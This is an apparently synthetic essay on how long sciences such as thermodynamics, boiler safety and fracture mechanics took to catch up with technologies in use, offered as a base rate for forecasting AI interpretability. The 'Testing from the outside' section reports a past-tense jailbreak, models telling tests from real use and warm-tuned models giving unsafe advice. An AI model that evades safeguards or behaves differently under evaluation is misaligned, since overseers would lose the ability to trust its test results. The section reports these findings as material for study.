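# How Quickly Diagnostic Sciences Have Caught Up with the Technologies They Study

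## Technologies used before they are understood, and why the delay matters for AI

A diagnostic science consists of the knowledge and instruments that people use to explain how a technology works and fails, and to find faults in a particular example of it. For an airliner, it includes the theory of how cracks grow in metal and the probes that mechanics use to look for cracks in one wing. Many technologies came into wide use long before anyone had such a science. People built and sailed ships for millennia on experience alone, and physicists did not write down the equations that govern the flow of water until the nineteenth century, as Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) recounts. The lag is the number of years between a technology's first regular use and a stated marker of maturity in the science that explains it.

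Artificial intelligence is now in wide use before it is understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. It also finds that nobody can yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular output. Interpretability research tries to explain this by tracing a model's behaviour to its internal workings. Some of the people closest to this research expect quick results. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, bet in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that there would be a reliable way to diagnose models within five to ten years. Whether such a schedule is plausible depends partly on the research and partly on how long earlier sciences took to catch up with technologies already in use.

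The best-known answer from within machine learning gives the order in which technologies and their theories appeared, but no dates. In a 2017 award talk at the machine-learning conference NIPS, Ali Rahimi likened the field's practice to alchemy because so many of its methods lacked a theory. Yann LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that this was normal. He wrote that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

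However, LeCun chose cases that fit his point. Satellite navigation depended on a theory that already existed. Quanta Magazine notes that without Einstein's general theory of relativity, the positions on a phone would drift by about seven miles a day. LeCun's list also gives no durations, so a theory that arrives ten years after the machine counts the same as one that arrives a hundred years after it. A forecaster mainly needs to know how long that delay will be.

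### How a neural network comes to work without a detailed design

A conventional program follows instructions that a person wrote, but today's AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons, after the cells of the brain. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. The connection strengths are called weights, and a large model has billions or trillions of them.

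Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. The developers supply examples and a measure of error. For a language model, the error is large when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. An algorithm then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and moves the weight a little in the better direction. In the notation of Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the simplest version of this step is

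θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the error, ∇L for the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. The computer repeats the step over an immense quantity of data.

That formula contains no rules for grammar, arithmetic or French. A trained network can handle all three because weights that do so produce fewer errors. In a network that recognises images, the early layers typically come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, without anyone having written a rule for either. Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the network's overall design and how it is trained, but not its individual weights.

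Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and every intermediate number in a network, which is more access than most sciences have to what they study. The common label "black box" is therefore slightly misleading. They argue that the obstacle is the network's complexity. A network spreads what it represents over many neurons, so an investigator who can see everything still may not know which part is responsible for a given behaviour.

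Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into parts and steps a person can follow. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports a small success. Researchers trained language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. They then studied how a model closes a quotation in Python, where text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. They removed everything the model did not need for this task and found a circuit of a few parts. It registers single and double marks on separate channels. Two neurons convert these into one signal that a quotation mark is present and another for its type. A further operation copies the type from the opening mark to the end of the text,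 where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit still completed the task after the researchers removed the rest of the network, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. OpenAI adds that the models were far smaller than leading ones, and that large parts of even these remained unexplained.

### Know-how, general theory and diagnosis

"Understanding" a technology can mean several things, including know-how, general theory and diagnosis. With know-how alone, a company can manufacture an anti-inflammatory painkiller and a doctor can prescribe it, knowing only that it relieved pain in trials. Pharmacologists may later develop a general theory, applicable to every patient, of which process in the body the drug blocks and why blocking it dulls pain. But neither know-how nor theory is enough to establish whether a particular patient has a stomach ulcer that the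 drug could cause to bleed. For that, the doctor needs an examination or instrument that finds the fault in that patient's body, and some idea of how often it misses one.

These kinds of knowledge can advance separately. A doctor can find the ulcer with an endoscope without knowing how the drug works, and would still need the endoscope even with a complete theory of the drug.

In AI, practice is far ahead of theory. Simon and colleagues concede that developers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in their daily work. But they argue that a general theory is emerging, which they propose to call learning mechanics. It would predict broad statistical features of training, such as how performance improves with the size of a model, and deliberately leave out most of the detail. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability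 to biology. Even if learning mechanics could predict a model's average error to three decimal places, it might still not show whether the model had learned to deceive its users. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wants interpretability to provide an instrument that could detect such problems, which he compares to an MRI scanner.

The distinction also shows that LeCun and Amodei only appear to disagree. LeCun regards technology without theory as normal, while Amodei calls the present ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". LeCun is talking about general theory. He writes that it is unfair to criticise James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, a founder of thermodynamics. But Watt knew what each valve in his engine was for because he had put it there. The makers of a neural network don't know what each of its parts is for, so Amodei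 is right on that point, at least about machines. Medicine is the exception, since nobody designed the human body either, and doctors have long treated it with drugs whose action they could not explain.

A single date for when people "understood" steam or flight would mix up different achievements, so dating each case requires several markers of maturity, from reproducing an effect to using a diagnostic method routinely.

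### Testing from the outside

Without a diagnostic science, people judge a technology by what it does. Black-box testing means judging a system by its inputs and outputs without looking inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, treats this as the minimum that any auditor should be able to do. Because the method ignores the internal workings, auditors can apply one standard procedure to very different systems and easily question an AI system repeatedly. On this view, the results are also sure to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

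That assurance is too strong, because it covers only the inputs the auditor thought of and assumes that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes problems with both. Some researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Others found that language models given extra training to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their scores on standard tests stayed much the same. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit from the outside to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative but should not be relied on.

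*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues for giving auditors white-box access, which includes a model's weights and internal signals. This access allows auditors to run stronger attacks on the model and interpret it more thoroughly. How much they gain, though, depends on how well they can understand the model's internals. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that computer scientists cannot yet offer comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

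### Forecasting from the case and forecasting from similar cases

One way to estimate when interpretability will mature is to study which of its problems remain, how quickly the last ones were solved, and how many people are working on them. Another is to ask how long comparable sciences took. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described these two kinds of evidence in *Intuitive Prediction*. To predict how long a patient will live, a forecaster can use the patient's own age, health and medical history, or survival statistics for similar patients. Forecasting from the details of a case is now called the inside view, and forecasting from similar cases is called the outside view. *The outside view*, a teaching text, illustrates them with a team writing a textbook. Those who knew the plan estimated the finishing date from its details, while a curriculum expert made a separate estimate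 using only similar projects.

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the one being forecast. The base rate is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred in that class. *Forecasting*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, suggests using the average of three to five similar cases as a starting point.

Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely on the details of a case, however scanty, and neglect the statistics they have. This makes their schedules too optimistic, an error Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy. Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missing their own deadlines. Wishful thinking is not the only cause, since the error often persists where people are penalized for it. Much of it comes from small risks adding up. A building is finished on time only if the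 materials arrive, the workers do not strike and the weather holds. If ten such conditions each have an independent 95 per cent chance of going well, the chance that all ten do is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. A planner who looks at the conditions one by one sees nothing to worry about. Adding some slack at the end seldom corrects this, because the new estimate stays too close to the original. The time that past projects took, by contrast, already reflects delays from strikes and bad weather.

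The remedy that Kahneman and Tversky propose keeps the expert's judgement but pulls it towards the average of the reference class:

forecast = class average + r × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates of this type and what actually happened, from 0 for worthless estimates to 1 for perfect ones. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. If the publisher can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 per cent of the time, r is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. If an expert's estimates had no record of success, r would be 0 and the forecast would be the average.

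Few people can have a record of accurately predicting when a science will mature. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, weather forecasters, who learn the outcome the next day, judged their own uncertainty about temperatures well. But when most people were asked for a range with a 98 per cent chance of containing some unknown quantity, the quantity typically fell outside it more than a quarter of the time. A forecast of when interpretability will mature therefore needs a wide range of years as well as a central estimate.

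There are serious objections to using the outside view here. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledge that choosing a reference class is difficult, since a broad class gives more data but mixes unlike things, while a narrow one may contain nothing resembling the outcome in question. They list the date of a cure for leukaemia among the problems that are essentially unique, with little past experience to draw on. The date at which researchers will be able to diagnose AI models looks similar. Kahneman and Tversky partly address the difficulty by changing the quantity being compared. Development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost, but easier to compare by the percentage by which they overran their budgets. The lag between use and understanding may similarly make it possible to compare boilers and drugs, which have little else in common. However, Kahneman and Tversky warned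 that nobody had yet systematically evaluated their procedure.

Past patterns can also make forecasters too pessimistic. According to *Forecasting*, skilled forecasters expected AI models to improve from 44 to 57 per cent on one standard test by June 2022. The models reached 68 per cent, a score the forecasters had rated extremely unlikely, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent shortly afterwards. The forecast concerned what AI can do, not how well people can explain it, but its error is a reason not to treat any base rate as an upper limit on the speed of progress.

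To apply the method to interpretability, a forecaster first has to date the historical cases by common markers and calculate a base rate and its spread. The forecaster then measures interpretability by the same markers, adjusts the base rate for the ways AI differs from earlier technologies, and consults published forecasts last. Someone who starts with a published forecast of five years will tend to adjust it only to six or seven, however long the earlier sciences took.

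## Deciding when a delay starts and ends: steam engines and boilers

The steam engine is the usual example of a machine that came before its science, and it is on LeCun's list. Historians broadly agree on what happened and when, but the measured delay ranges from 55 to 162 years because people choose different start and end events. Aircraft, drugs and software raise the same problem, so a forecaster needs one dating procedure for all of them.

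### Starting the clock

In 1698 Thomas Savery patented a steam pump designed to drain mines. Metalworkers of the time could not build vessels that held high-pressure steam, and the pump failed at draining mines, as Ferguson explains in *The Origins of the Steam Engine* (1963). Thomas Newcomen's engine, which went to work near Birmingham in 1712, could drain them. By 1769 engineers had built almost 600 Newcomen engines, according to a University of Houston series on the history of engineering.

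The delay could be counted from the first working device, first regular use or mass use. The first working device is often the easiest to date, but a count from 1698 includes years when few people used the steam engine and few had a reason to look for an explanation. By the time of mass use, many people need the explanation and there are plenty of failures to learn from. However, no natural threshold separates mass use from ordinary use, so a forecaster who wants a short lag can always set the threshold higher. First regular use, which for the steam engine means 1712, is the best default because by then someone is paying for the machine and loses money when it stops.

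### Five markers for the end

Five markers, each with its own test, date the end of the delay.

| Marker | Test |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | Investigators can produce the effect or the failure at will, and measure it. |
| Explanation | Specialists accept an account of the cause, and its main points have held up since. |
| Prediction | A rule gives correct numbers for new cases. |
| Detection | Inspectors find hidden faults in a working item before it fails, and know how often they miss one. |
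| Routine use | A code or regulator requires the method, or it is standard practice across the industry. |

Investigators usually reproduce a failure early, because once they can burst a boiler on purpose, they can change one condition at a time and see which ones matter. The order of the later steps varies. Inspectors may find cracks before anyone can explain why they grow, and a legislature may require an inspection that nobody has shown to work.

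To date a case, a forecaster names one technology and one science, chooses the starting point, and decides what would pass each test before looking up any dates. The forecaster should record the year in which people in the field could use the result, which may be well after it was first published, or a range if historians disagree. If the event has not happened by the end of the evidence, the case is censored, and the forecaster knows only the minimum lag.

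Settling the tests first prevents the common error of moving the end point. Otherwise, someone who believes science is slow can keep asking for a fuller theory, and someone who believes it is quick can stop at the first promising result.

### From Newcomen's pump to the theory of heat

Newcomen hung a piston from one end of a pivoted beam and a pump rod from the other. A boiler filled the cylinder under the piston with steam, and a jet of cold water condensed the steam. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum, which raised the pump rod. The 1712 engine made about 14 strokes a minute and produced about six horsepower.

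The engineer John Smeaton later studied this type of engine by changing one feature at a time. Cohen (2009), in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition for the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that Smeaton raised its efficiency from about 0.5 to 1 per cent. According to *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021), the engine he built at Chacewater in Cornwall in 1775 produced 72 horsepower. It replaced two engines that together produced 60 horsepower, and it used roughly 60 per cent as much coal. Smeaton could by then alter an engine's performance and measure the change, which meets the test for reproduction 63 years after Newcomen's engine started work.

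In 1763 James Watt began repairing a model Newcomen engine for the University of Glasgow. He worked out that much of the heat went into rewarming the cylinder, because each jet of cold water chilled the metal along with the steam. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. His first successful full-sized engine followed in 1775, and Ferguson puts Watt's design at twice the fuel efficiency of the best Newcomen engines.

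Neither man knew how much further an engine could improve. The French engineer Sadi Carnot took up that question in a short book in 1824. Most physicists then thought heat was a fluid, called caloric, that could not be made or destroyed. Carnot compared an engine to a waterwheel, with caloric doing work as it "fell" from the hot boiler to the cold condenser. He then imagined a reversible engine, which could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from cold to hot. If some other engine got more work out of the same heat, it could drive the reversible engine backwards, which would return all the heat to the boiler and leave some work over. Repeating this would produce endless work from nothing, which is impossible, so no engine can get more work from the same heat than the reversible one. Its performance depends only on the temperatures of the boiler and condenser, whether it runs on steam,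 air or alcohol vapour.

In modern terms, an engine takes heat Qh from the boiler, turns part of it into work W and gives up the remainder, Qc, to the condenser. Its efficiency is W/Qh, which equals 1 − Qc/Qh. In a reversible engine the two quantities of heat stand in the same ratio as the two temperatures, counted from absolute zero, and so

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

where Th is the temperature of the boiler and Tc that of the condenser, both in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273).

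Newcomen's boiler ran at little more than 100 °C, or 373 K. If the cooling water was at 15 °C, or 288 K, Carnot's formula limits the engine's efficiency to 1 − 288/373, or about 23 per cent. The engine achieved about 0.5 per cent, partly because the steam in the cylinder never cooled to 15 °C. Newcomen's vacuum was about half an atmosphere, which corresponds to steam at about 81 °C, and between 100 °C and 81 °C the limit is only 5 per cent. Most of the remaining gap came from heat used to reheat the cylinder and heat lost up the chimney, which Carnot's formula leaves out.

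Carnot reached the right conclusion despite a mistaken account of heat. He believed that as much heat left the engine as entered it, when in fact some of it turns into work. He could hardly have discovered this error by measuring real engines. Kostic (2025), in *2024 'Key Reflections' on the 1824 Sadi Carnot's 'Réflexions' and 200 Year Legacy*, points out that the engines of the day were less than 5 per cent efficient, so the heat going in and coming out was equal within experimental error.

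The mistake made the calculated limits too high. Carnot estimated that a kilogram of carbon could raise at most 3,920 cubic metres of water by one metre, though he admitted the estimate was rough. By the modern conversion between heat and work, that is almost a third more energy than was in the heat he started from. In 1849 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, repeated the calculation with much better data on steam but the same assumption about heat. For a boiler at 140 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, he calculated a maximum of 440 foot-pounds of work per unit of heat. The correct formula gives about 373.

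Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and Kelvin in 1851 removed the error by accepting that heat turns into work, and they rebuilt Carnot's argument on a new premise. In Clausius's version, the premise is that heat does not pass by itself from a cold body to a hot one. *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* dates the birth of classical thermodynamics to these attempts to save Carnot's theorem. Explanation and prediction therefore both date from 1850–51, about 139 years after Newcomen's engine. Ferguson is stricter and dates a clear understanding of the engine to around 1860.

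Many accounts end the delay with Carnot instead. The University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat*, for instance, credits him with formulating the second law of thermodynamics in 1824. This mistakes a science's first publication for its maturity. Carnot printed 600 copies of his book at his own expense, and according to Asimov Press it was largely ignored until the engineer Émile Clapeyron drew attention to it in 1834. Even an engineer who read it in 1824 would have taken some impossible figures from it.

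The possible starts and ends combine as follows, in years.

| Start | Carnot's book, 1824 | Clausius and Kelvin, 1851 | Ferguson's date, about 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savery's patent, 1698 | 126 | 153 | 162 |
| Newcomen's engine at work, 1712 | 112 | 139 | 148 |
| Almost 600 engines built, 1769 | 55 | 82 | 91 |

The longest and shortest lags differ by more than a century, although every date in the table is defensible.

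### What the engine owed to science

According to a well-known saying, science owes more to the steam engine than the steam engine owes to science. Writers usually attribute it to the physiologist Lawrence Joseph Henderson, sometimes with the year 1917, but Today in Science History's *Science owes more to the steam engine* reports no original source and nothing in print before 1960. People often take the saying to mean that engineers developed the steam engine without any help from science. If that is right, the delay is the length of time they worked without it.

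Ferguson and Cohen both reject that reading. Newcomen's engine worked by air pressure. The idea that air presses on everything beneath it was far from obvious, and Galileo, Torricelli and Pascal had established it only in the seventeenth century. Otto von Guericke and Christiaan Huygens then looked for ways to make the pressure do work, and in 1690 Huygens's former assistant Denis Papin published a design in which condensing steam drew down a piston. Ferguson calls this sequence an "indispensable prerequisite" of the engine.

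No surviving document shows that Newcomen knew of any of it. John Desaguliers, a scientific lecturer of the time, wrote that almost every improvement to the engine came about by chance. A Swedish engineer, Marten Triewald, reported that Newcomen discovered the cold-water jet when water accidentally leaked into the cylinder and the piston smashed through the bottom. Ferguson distrusts Desaguliers, who also spread a tale about a boy who automated the valves so he could go fishing. Even if the leak happened, Newcomen still had to work out from the wreckage what had caused the damage. Cohen goes further than Ferguson and argues that nobody could have assembled such a machine by trial and error without knowing about the vacuum. That part of his case rests on how hard the alternative is to imagine, and he leaves his opponents to show otherwise. The series of published designs leading up to Newcomen's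 engine is better evidence, though circumstantial.

The dispute over Watt concerns Joseph Black, the Glasgow professor who discovered latent heat, the heat water absorbs as it turns to steam without getting hotter. Black believed his discovery had suggested the improved engine to Watt, and Cosmos' *Joseph Black, teacher of genius* still gives that account. Watt denied this in *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*. He had himself measured how much steam the engine used at each stroke and how much cold water it took to condense that steam. Puzzled that so little steam could heat so much water, he went to Black, who explained latent heat. Watt wrote that the theory was useful for calculating quantities but "did not lead to the improvements I afterwards made". He said they came from knowing that cold bodies condense steam and that water in a vacuum boils below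 100 °F. Newcomen's cylinder therefore had to cool below that temperature at every stroke to produce a good vacuum.

Watt had an interest in denying Black's influence, but Black's own testimony supports him. In a statement for a patent trial in 1796–97, Black called Watt the sole inventor of the improvement. Still, Watt's account doesn't show that he worked without science. He credited the fact about boiling in a vacuum to experiments by William Cullen and others, and his own measurements were as careful as any physicist's.

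The saying is therefore fair about thermodynamics but wrong about the physics of air pressure, which was decades old when Newcomen's engine began running. The 139-year lag applies only to the science of heat and work.

### Why boilers need dates of their own

Thermodynamics limits how much work an engine can get from heat, but it cannot show whether a particular boiler is about to burst. Engineers approached that problem separately and started later. Newcomen's boiler resembled a brewer's kettle, and its safety valve opened at about 1.5 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States did not begin building high-pressure engines until around 1800. Measuring the delay in boiler safety from 1712 treats two technologies as one and adds almost 90 years before the dangerous high-pressure engines were in use.

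Explosions on American river steamboats made the danger plain. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that steamboat explosions killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. After the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13, the House of Representatives considered banning high-pressure engines on boats, but the proposal failed. Members had almost no information about boilers to go on, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology.

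In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, to investigate. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under the physicist Alexander Dallas Bache ran experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. The team found that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, contrary to a popular theory that boilers burst because the hydrogen exploded. Injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, and adding more water lowered it further, contrary to another theory that the water flashed into vapour and burst the boiler. The team also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

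Rivermen already knew that explosions were associated with low water in the boiler, but they didn't know why. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pumps that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. The water level fell, and the flames heated and weakened the exposed metal. A separately driven feed pump, which boatmen called the "doctor", removed this cause and came into wide use shortly before 1852.

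The Franklin Institute published its report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies, and the arguments about hydrogen and steam went on. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000, and Langlois and colleagues treat that year as the turning point in popular understanding. If a result counts when people in the field can use it, the explanation dates from 1849, and the Institute's report is another first paper.

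### Laws, tests and what they found

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required inspectors to examine each boiler twice a year but gave them no criteria. Inspectors lived on the five-dollar fee the boat's owner paid for each visit. Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough visual inspection essentially useless without a pressure test, and they found no statistically significant effect of this law on explosions.

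The law of 1852 was much stricter. It capped the working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required safety valves, one of them in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it. Inspectors, now paid by the government, licensed the engineers and tested each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working level.

The test was useful because it could expose a weak boiler while it was full of cold water, which does not explode when the metal gives way. The stress in the wall of a cylinder is the pressure multiplied by the radius and divided by the thickness. A typical river boiler was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch wrought iron, so at the legal maximum of 110 pounds per square inch, the stress was 110 × 21 / 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. Good wrought iron breaks at roughly five times that stress. Riveted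 joints reduced the margin, but a boiler that burst at its normal pressure was probably weak from overheating, corrosion or bad iron.

Scholars disagree about how much the law achieved. The historian John G. Burke described a failing, unregulated industry that federal law brought under control. Langlois and colleagues reply that travel was already becoming safer. Their five-year averages fall from 17 explosions per billion person-miles in 1831–35 to 9 in 1846–50 and 2 in 1856–60. The rate nearly halved under an earlier law that did little, then fell by almost four-fifths in the decade that included the new one. Their statistical model, projected forward from the years before the new law, predicts more than twice as many explosions for 1853–60 as took place. Burke was wrong about the earlier trend, but the new law does seem to have worked. It is harder to say which part worked, because the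 tests, locked valves and licences came in together and the doctor pump was already spreading.

For the same reason, 1852 does not meet the full test for detection. Inspectors were finding weak boilers before they failed, but had not measured how often they missed one. A boiler could pass a pressure test and still have a flaw that grew over the following months, and testing with cold water could not reproduce the effect of a fire on the metal. Methods for finding a crack before it becomes dangerous came later, from the study of metal fatigue.

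The steamboat laws did not cover factory boilers, which insurers began inspecting in the 1860s. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had to pay when a boiler it insured exploded, so it had good reason to look for faults first. Even so, its records show 365 boiler explosions across the United States in 1897. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued its first boiler code in 1914–15, with common rules for construction and safe pressure that states could adopt as law.

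The records for the two technologies, with the lag in brackets, are as follows.

| Marker | Steam engine and thermodynamics, from 1712 | High-pressure boiler and boiler safety, from about 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 1775, Smeaton's measured improvements (63 years) | 1836, Franklin Institute's experiments (36 years) |
| Explanation | 1850–51, Clausius and Kelvin (about 139 years) | 1849, findings widely distributed (49 years) |
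| Prediction | 1850–51, correct limit on efficiency (about 139 years) | By 1915, code rules for safe pressure (at most 115 years) |
| Detection | Dated under boilers | Pressure tests from 1852, but no known rate of misses by 1915 (censored, more than 115 years) |
| Routine use | About 1860 at the earliest (148 years or more) | 1852 on passenger steamboats (52 years); 1915 on land (115 years) |

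## Cracks in metal: from railway axles to aircraft inspection

A boiler inspector in 1852 could burst a weak boiler in a test, but could not find a crack in a boiler that survived or predict how fast the crack would grow. Engineers took more than a century to learn to do both, mostly by studying axles, ships and aircraft that had broken. Fracture mechanics is the science of when a crack in a loaded solid will grow. It also covers metal fatigue, in which a part breaks after many repetitions of a load too small to break it the first time.

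### Axles that broke under ordinary loads

On 8 May 1842 the leading locomotive of a train from Versailles to Paris broke an axle. The carriages behind piled into it and caught fire, and at least 52 people died. Broken axles were common. Schütz (1996) reports in *A History of Fatigue* that by 1854 a member of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers in London had seen a collection of hundreds, if not thousands, of them. In 1842 the Scottish engineer William Rankine sensibly suggested that smiths forge axles with a thicker hub and well-rounded shoulders. Others thought that vibration had turned the iron crystalline, or blamed the earth's magnetism.

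August Wöhler, who was in charge of rolling stock on a Prussian railway, began by measuring the loads on axles. He fitted carriages with a lever that scratched the axle's greatest bend on a zinc plate, and ran them for 22,000 km. The worst bends came less than once a mile, and an axle's bearings wore out after about 200,000 miles, so Wöhler reasoned that an axle was safe if it could survive 200,000 bends of that size. From 1860 he published the results of tests on machines that bent axles and smaller specimens repeatedly until they broke. In his final report, in 1870, he concluded that repeated stresses well below a metal's ordinary strength would break it, and that how much the stress varied mattered more than its peak.

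Designers could use Wöhler's allowable stresses, although nobody yet knew what happened inside the metal. Wöhler had seen barely visible cracks in cast-steel axles grow inwards by 20 mm or more over several years, but he had no theory to explain it. Smith and Hillmansen (2004), in *A brief historical overview of the fatigue of railway axles*, say the early accidents led to a "phenomenological understanding". Engineers came to see fatigue as the formation and growth of a crack only in the second half of the twentieth century, largely through research for the aircraft industry.

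### Griffith's energy argument

The theory of cracks began with a different question, why solids are so weak. Physicists can estimate a material's strength from the forces between its atoms. *The Dynamics of Rapid Fracture* (2013) puts such estimates at between about a third and an eighth of Young's modulus, a measure of stiffness. By these estimates, window glass should stretch by at least 10 per cent before it breaks, but it stretches far less.

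In 1913 Charles Inglis calculated how a hole concentrates stress in a stretched plate. At the end of an elliptical hole the stress is

σ(tip) = σ(1 + 2a/b)

where σ is the stress far from the hole, a is half its length across the direction of pull and b is half its width. For a round hole a equals b, and the stress triples. For a perfectly sharp crack b is zero and the stress becomes infinite, so the slightest pull ought to break anything with a crack in it. Since cracked cups survive for years, the peak stress could not by itself decide whether a crack would run.

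The English engineer A. A. Griffith solved this in 1920–21 by counting energy instead. When a crack lengthens, the stretched plate around it relaxes and releases energy. The crack also creates two new surfaces, which costs energy. In a plate of unit thickness with a crack of length 2a, the release is πσ²a²/E and the cost is 4aγ, where γ is the energy needed to make a unit area of surface. The cost rises in proportion to the length and the release rises with its square, so beyond some length the crack supplies its own energy and runs. At that point a little extra growth releases exactly what it costs, 2πσ²a/E = 4γ, and the stress that breaks the plate is

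σ(f) = √(2Eγ/πa)

A crack four times as long therefore halves the strength. Griffith checked this on glass bulbs and tubes in which he had made cracks of known length. Their strength fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the crack's length, as *Non-classical scaling of strength with size in marine biological fibers* (2024) recounts. Structural engineers nevertheless made almost no use of his explanation or formula for more than 25 years.

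### Ships that broke in still water

Late on 16 January 1943 the new tanker *Schenectady* broke in two at a dock in Portland, Oregon, with a bang audible a mile away. The air was at about −3 °C and the water was calm. TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the British welding institute, gives the calculated stress in the deck as only 68 megapascals, a fraction of what ship steel normally withstands. The crack had started at a defective weld where the design concentrated the stress. In March another tanker, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two in a moderate sea at the entrance to New York harbour. The US government set up a board of investigation in April.

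The board dated its conclusions July 1946, and the Navy Department published them as *Final report of board of investigation* (1947). The board had considered 4,694 welded merchant ships from the wartime building programme. According to TWI, 970 of them, about one in five, had suffered fractures, but few of these were disasters. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*, though written to defend the builder of the *Schenectady*, cites the board's report for its figures of 25 ships whose main deck or bottom broke completely, eight ships lost at sea and 26 deaths.

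The board blamed notches combined with steel that was sensitive to them. A notch is any sharp corner, weld flaw or small crack that concentrates stress. Some steel that stretches around a notch when warm will snap when cold, and the purchasing specifications of the time did not exclude it. Ordinary tests could miss this weakness. The steel plates of the tanker *Capitan* met the standards for strength and ductility, but the ship broke in two under tow in December 1948 as the air cooled from 69 °F to about 35 °F. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, traced the break to small, rusted cracks that earlier bumps had left in a strip of moulding. According to the covering letter to the embassy of Argentina, whose government owned the ship, buyers had not recognised notch sensitivity as important, and the crew could not have foreseen the break.

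Welding, which people often blame for these failures, contributed to them, but the steel could crack this way without it. *A Critical Survey of Brittle Fracture in Carbon Plate Steel Structures* collected 64 failures of bridges, tanks and other structures on land, going back to at least 1879. Many of the structures were riveted, the cracks sometimes crossed riveted joints, and the survey found no evidence that welding had changed the rate of failure. Welding contributed to the ship failures because welds had flaws of their own and because a welded hull is one continuous piece of metal through which a crack can keep going. Half the fractures in tankers of the *Schenectady*'s type began in welds at places where the design was otherwise sound. Shipyards cut slots in existing hulls and riveted straps over them to stop cracks, a remedy that the *Capitan* letter calls "admittedly only a defensive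 solution".

Investigators based a practical rule on the Charpy test, in which a swinging hammer breaks a small notched bar and how far the hammer swings afterwards shows how much energy the bar absorbed. By the early 1950s they had found that wartime steel plate absorbing at least 20 joules at a given temperature was unlikely to start a brittle fracture at that temperature. Steels with a different composition or heat treatment needed higher values.

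Experimenters also had unusual trouble reproducing the failure. In the laboratory, notched but otherwise undamaged ship plate stretched before it broke, even when cold. Twelve years after the board explained the fractures, Mylonas, Drucker and Brunton (1958) reported, in *Static Brittle-Fracture Initiation at Net Stress 40% of Yield*, the first controlled brittle fracture of unwelded plate well below the stress at which it should have begun to stretch. They did this by first using up some of the steel's ductility.

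### Why Griffith's theory waited

Griffith's formula was more than 20 years old when the *Schenectady* broke, but it would have misled anyone who applied it to a ship. For a steel plate with a crack 20 mm long (a = 0.01 m), E of 200 gigapascals and a surface energy of about 2 joules per square metre, the formula predicts fracture at 5 MPa, less than a tenth of the stress in the *Schenectady*'s deck. Real steel plates with such cracks carry far more stress because the metal at the crack tip flows before it breaks, which absorbs energy, whereas glass hardly flows.

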